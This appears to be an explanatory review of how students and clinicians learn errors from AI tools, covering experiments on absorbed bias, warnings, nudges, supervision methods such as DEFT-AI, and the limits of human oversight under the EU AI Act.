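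The two-point shift was only a twelfth of the algorithm's bias, but the shift reached 5 points in a follow-up with 150 trials. Participants didn't notice it. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the measured influence of the two was equal. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, so a test that measured only the size of their mistakes would not have detected the change.

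This reasoning applies less well to chatbots. A wrong label on one tissue sample concerns only that sample, but a false statement such as "a normal ferritin rules out iron deficiency" is a general rule, and a student who believes it can apply it to every later patient. A chatbot could give that answer to one student in fifty, at random, and still leave that student with a systematic error. Whether a chatbot's errors are random or the same for every student would matter mostly to teachers, who can prepare for a mistake the whole class makes but not for fifty different ones.

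LLM errors fall somewhere between the two kinds. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined 2,389 pieces of LLM feedback given to 70 students on a mock statistics exam. Although teachers had given the model the correct answers, 7% of the feedback contained an error, broadly defined to include anything confusing, or about two errors per student. Errors occurred in 25 of the 38 tasks and were more frequent in some than in others, so students working on the same task could meet similar errors.

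### Later tests with chatbots

Some research on chatbots in education tests students later, when they work alone. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot. In a later exam without the chatbot, they did worse than students who had never practised with one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in supervised maths tests. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25% on the kinds of problem that students could easily hand to AI, relative to the kinds they couldn't.

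Both results are evidence of never-skilling. The students hadn't learned the mathematics, and nothing suggests that they had learned false mathematics from the chatbot.

A study of online learners comes closer to testing for learned errors. Its researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology, programmed it to make certain errors. *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* (2025) reports that most learners struggled to spot the errors, even with reading materials and internet access, and that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes. Absorbed errors could explain this result, but so could confusion or a failure to learn the correct method. The study also did not assign learners to groups at random.

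In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, by contrast, learners using a maths tutor whose feedback was entirely hallucinated still improved from pre-test to post-test, and by more than learners who got no feedback. They also spent longer on the problems and reported more confusion, so perhaps the bad feedback made them work things out for themselves. Average scores can rise even when learners absorb a few errors, but the result suggests that wrong feedback need not make learners worse overall, at least when they can tell that something is wrong.

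### Whether a learned error is harder to remove than a gap

Tsim and colleagues conjecture that unlearning is harder than learning from scratch. They base this on general research on memory and on revising false beliefs, which predates today's chatbots. They list as open questions whether mis-skilled clinical reasoning can be corrected, and how.

The tissue experiments offer only a hint. In the second experiment of 2023, the error rate roughly halved once the AI was off, although nobody had corrected the participants, so some of what they had absorbed was evidently shallow. But they had learned the correct rule first and could fall back on it, and they could see the evidence in every picture. The ferritin student has no earlier rule to return to, and an anaemic patient's appearance won't show that the false one is wrong.

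One argument against the conjecture is that a student with one false rule makes a specific mistake that a teacher can name and correct in a sentence, whereas a student who never learned to interpret iron results needs to learn a whole method. The ferritin rule might be quite easy to fix once someone hears the student state it. A habit the learner has never put into words, such as underrating heart disease in women, is much harder for a teacher to identify and correct. The difficulty therefore probably depends on whether the learner has acquired a rule they can state or an unspoken habit.

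For a first comparison, researchers could use the tissue task, letting one group absorb the AI's error and giving another group no training. They could then teach both groups the correct rule and count how many samples each group needs before the mistakes stop.

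## How teaching and supervision can catch learned errors

A warning is the simplest remedy and has the most direct evidence behind it. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with the tissue task, in which an AI keeps mislabelling one type of sample and participants later sort samples without the AI. The first experiment involved 175 university students. Before they started, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 adults recruited online, the researchers replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

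The table gives error rates after the AI was gone, on the type of sample it had mislabelled.

| Experiment | Warned of errors | Told "80% correct" | Told neither | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 13% | 19% | no such group |
| Second | 13–14% | not tested | 24–31% | no such group |
| Third | 15% | not tested | 24% | 6% |

In each experiment, warned participants repeated the AI's error roughly 40% to 60% less often than participants who were told nothing. This consistency is more persuasive than the individual comparisons, because error rates without the AI's help did not differ significantly between groups in the first experiment, or between warned and unwarned AI users in the third. Vicente and Matute stress that the warned group in the third experiment did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI. But the warned group's error rate was 15% and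 the other group's was 6%, so the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that the warning removed the problem.

They also recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, which takes no extra effort. Students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", though the difference could be due to chance.

While the AI was on, the general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment. In the third, however, warned participants still got 32% of the mislabelled type wrong, compared with 35% for unwarned participants and 4% for people working alone. Warnings also made no significant difference to how people later classified the ambiguous samples, which were half dark and half light. A warning may therefore work mainly by getting people to look at the evidence again, which helps little when the evidence doesn't settle the question, as is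 the case for the student with the false ferritin rule.

Knowing how often an AI errs doesn't show learners which answers are wrong. In the first experiment, the students who were given no figure for the AI's error rate estimated it at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups, but they still made the most errors.

### Training and nudges

A course on AI may not be enough to protect people from its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the suggestions in three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and this group reasoned less accurately. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average result probably understates the effect on those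 who did.

The trial doesn't show whether the training worked. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The training could have prevented most of the harm or none of it. The physicians also had ChatGPT available throughout, so the trial measured automation bias and not what they would later do alone.

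A second trial from the same group, registered as Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is designed to test a nudge, a small change in how the software presents its advice. Physicians will again see six cases, half with planted errors. The nudge states the model's baseline accuracy and gives a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The registry lists the trial as not yet enrolling.

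The colour signal is the more promising half because it could show physicians which answers to check. People will check only if it is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. But a colour signal helps only if the model's confidence is lower when its answer is wrong. A model that has the ferritin rule wrong might assign it high confidence every time, and the signal would make the error more convincing.

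### What a supervisor can ask

A supervisor can find the particular false rule and correct it, which neither a warning nor a signal can do. Abdulnour and colleagues, whose review gave an early definition of mis-skilling, propose a method for this called DEFT-AI, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about using AI.

Suppose the ferritin student tells a supervisor that an anaemic patient with rheumatoid arthritis can't be iron deficient because the ferritin is normal. The supervisor first asks how the student reached that conclusion, whether AI played any part, and what the student asked it. The student states the rule and says it came from a chatbot. The supervisor then asks what evidence supports the rule, what evidence supports relying on that chatbot, and whether anything about this patient might make the rule fail. If the student doesn't mention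 inflammation, the supervisor can point out this gap, then explain why inflammation raises ferritin and which further tests to order. Finally, the supervisor might recommend asking the chatbot for exceptions to any rule it gives and checking them in a textbook.

The method's main strength is that it makes the student say the rule aloud, so it would work less well on unspoken habits. A supervisor would also need to ask these questions on days when no one has used AI, because the ferritin student learned the rule eight months earlier and may have forgotten where it came from. Abdulnour and colleagues propose DEFT-AI as a teaching method without testing whether it removes learned errors.

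The evidence step can go wrong if the student answers with a source that the chatbot supplied. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with an LLM that cited sources. They resisted 92% of its wrong recommendations when they judged that no source supported the answer, but only 35% when they judged that at least one did. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a supervisor would do better to ask for evidence that the student found elsewhere.

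The most favourable study of supervised AI use, by Xin and colleagues, followed 372 senior medical students through 12 months of clinical rotations. Senior clinicians supervised the students as they used AI tools to read images and support decisions. Students who used the tools more later reported higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher critical thinking scores. These results seem to conflict with Teng and colleagues' trial, in which misleading explanations lowered students' scores and correct ones barely helped.

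*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the *npj Digital Medicine* editorial of June 2026, suggests two ways to reconcile the results. Xin and colleagues' students had supervisors and worked through real cases with the AI, whereas Teng and colleagues' students had no supervisors and read finished explanations during a test. The editorial does not consider supervision sufficient, because the benefits were weaker for students who had little experience with AI or lacked performance-oriented goals.

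Both suggestions are plausible, but the two studies may not conflict. Teng and colleagues counted wrong answers, while Xin and colleagues asked students to rate themselves. A student who has absorbed an AI's error could still sincerely report thinking more critically than before. Xin and colleagues' study also can't show what supervision contributed, since all the students had it.

### Committing first and planting errors

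Teachers could make learners commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In the skin study, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. According to Columbia DBMI, the researchers had not expected the effect to be so clear in experienced clinicians.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 US physicians to answer written cases before or after seeing an AI's analysis. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after revising their answers. Those who started with the AI scored 85%, not significantly more than 82%, but they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. These results don't favour answering first, but the AI performed well and the trial added no deliberate errors to its analysis, so physicians had more to gain from following it than from resisting it.

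In the trial, physicians who answered before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into the chat. The transcripts suggested that these answers influenced the AI's analysis, although its instructions told it to work independently. If a student pasted in an answer based on a false rule, the AI might endorse the rule. Students should therefore write their answers where the AI can't read them.

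When students commit to an answer before using AI, their teacher at least has a record of what changed. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's limitations, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a high rating did not indicate whether the influence had been good. Hayden and colleagues recommend following such exercises with a discussion led by a teacher, who can point out the changes for the worse.

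Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may not prevent mis-skilling, because the AI's earlier answers can already have influenced the learner. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's on every trial, and their first answers still drifted towards its bias.

Another proposal is to test learners on AI output that contains planted errors. *Flight rules for clinical AI* recommends simulations in which the AI fails, followed by a structured discussion, and unannounced breaks from AI during routine work. These proposals are modeled on aviation, where European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, but they have no trial results in medicine. Researchers have planted errors in many of the experiments on AI advice, including Qazi and colleagues', but to measure how people respond rather than to teach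 them.

An examiner who plants an error should reveal it straight afterwards, or students could learn it from the exercise. Passing the exam would show only that a student can reject a wrong answer on a screen. The examiner would need an unaided test some weeks later to find out whether the student has retained an error.

### When the supervisor shares the error

Every method that relies on a teacher assumes that the teacher knows the right answer. Many teachers do, and they can be demanding. Sánchez describes a study in which clinical experts assessed GPT-4's illness scripts for 184 diseases. They judged 56% of the scripts good enough for teaching, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate.

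Experts are less reliable when they can see an AI's answer. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers, and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Twelve of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than a radiologist would meet in practice, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled but not how often they err at work. Supervisors still have good reason to form their own view before looking at the AI's.

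Reaching an independent view doesn't help a supervisor who has already learned the AI's error. In the 2025 experiment with medical students, the unaided error rate was 1% for students who had never used the AI and 26% for those who had. If reviewers missed errors at the same rates, then out of 100 wrong AI outputs of the same type, a reviewer who had never used the AI would let one through, compared with 26 for a reviewer who had. These figures only illustrate how the problem grows, because the students were sorting coloured samples, not checking work as supervisors do.

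A second reviewer may not catch the errors a student misses. Suppose a student misses 26 of 100 errors and a supervisor checks the student's work. If the supervisor misses 1% of errors, an average of 0.26 errors get past them both. If the supervisor misses 26% of errors, independently of the student, about seven get past. If the supervisor has learned the same false rule as the student and applies it to the same cases, all 26 get past.

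This is a problem for laws that rely on human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can interpret the output, override it and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Vicente and Matute ask how a human overseer can be the ultimate safeguard when people can acquire new biases from the AI they oversee. Their general warning provided similar awareness of over-reliance, but in the third experiment it hardly reduced errors while the AI was on.

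According to Sánchez, the Act's high-risk obligations will apply to most AI-enabled medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Sánchez warns that a hospital could meet a requirement for human oversight by having someone countersign recommendations without examining them. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, also cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. A reviewer who has absorbed the AI's error is a harder problem than a careless one, because they could examine every recommendation carefully and still approve the wrong ones.

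To catch a shared error, someone has to compare the AI's answers with a source that doesn't depend on it, such as biopsy results or the patient's later course. Looking at many cases together also helps. Sánchez gives the example of a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the pattern hard to notice.

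### If AI is the better teacher

Teaching and supervision to catch AI errors may seem misplaced if the AI is right more often than the people checking it. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Human teachers also pass on errors, and Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A trainee who learned everything from the AI, including its mistakes, might well end up knowing more medicine than one taught by people.

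Checking also has drawbacks. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. One suggested reason is that physicians override good advice, and teaching students to distrust AI could make this more common.

If an AI makes fewer mistakes than the available teachers, keeping students away from it would probably leave them with more false beliefs. But people who use an accurate AI don't necessarily match its accuracy. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. Other trials, including Everett and colleagues', have found clear gains. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports that accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the LLM's help, though the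 same physicians often accepted wrong advice that seemed well sourced. None of these figures measures how accurate the physicians were afterwards without the AI.

Average accuracy also doesn't measure whether everyone makes the same mistakes. Suppose each human teacher gets a random 20 rules out of 100 wrong, while an AI gets ten wrong but teaches the same ten to everyone. Working alone, doctors taught by the AI will apply a false rule half as often as doctors taught by humans. Suppose every doctor then asks a colleague for a second opinion, and any disagreement leads them to the right answer. Two doctors with different human teachers will both have a given rule wrong 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20), so their error rate falls from 20% to 4%. Two doctors taught by the AI never disagree about the ten false rules, so their error rate stays at 10%.

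The numbers are invented, and the contrast is too sharp, because human teachers also share errors through textbooks and medical schools, while students use different chatbots, which don't always give the same answer. A shared error is also easier to correct once someone has found it, since one announcement can reach everyone who learned it. To find such errors, medical schools that teach with AI will still need some teachers and examiners who work out their answers without it.
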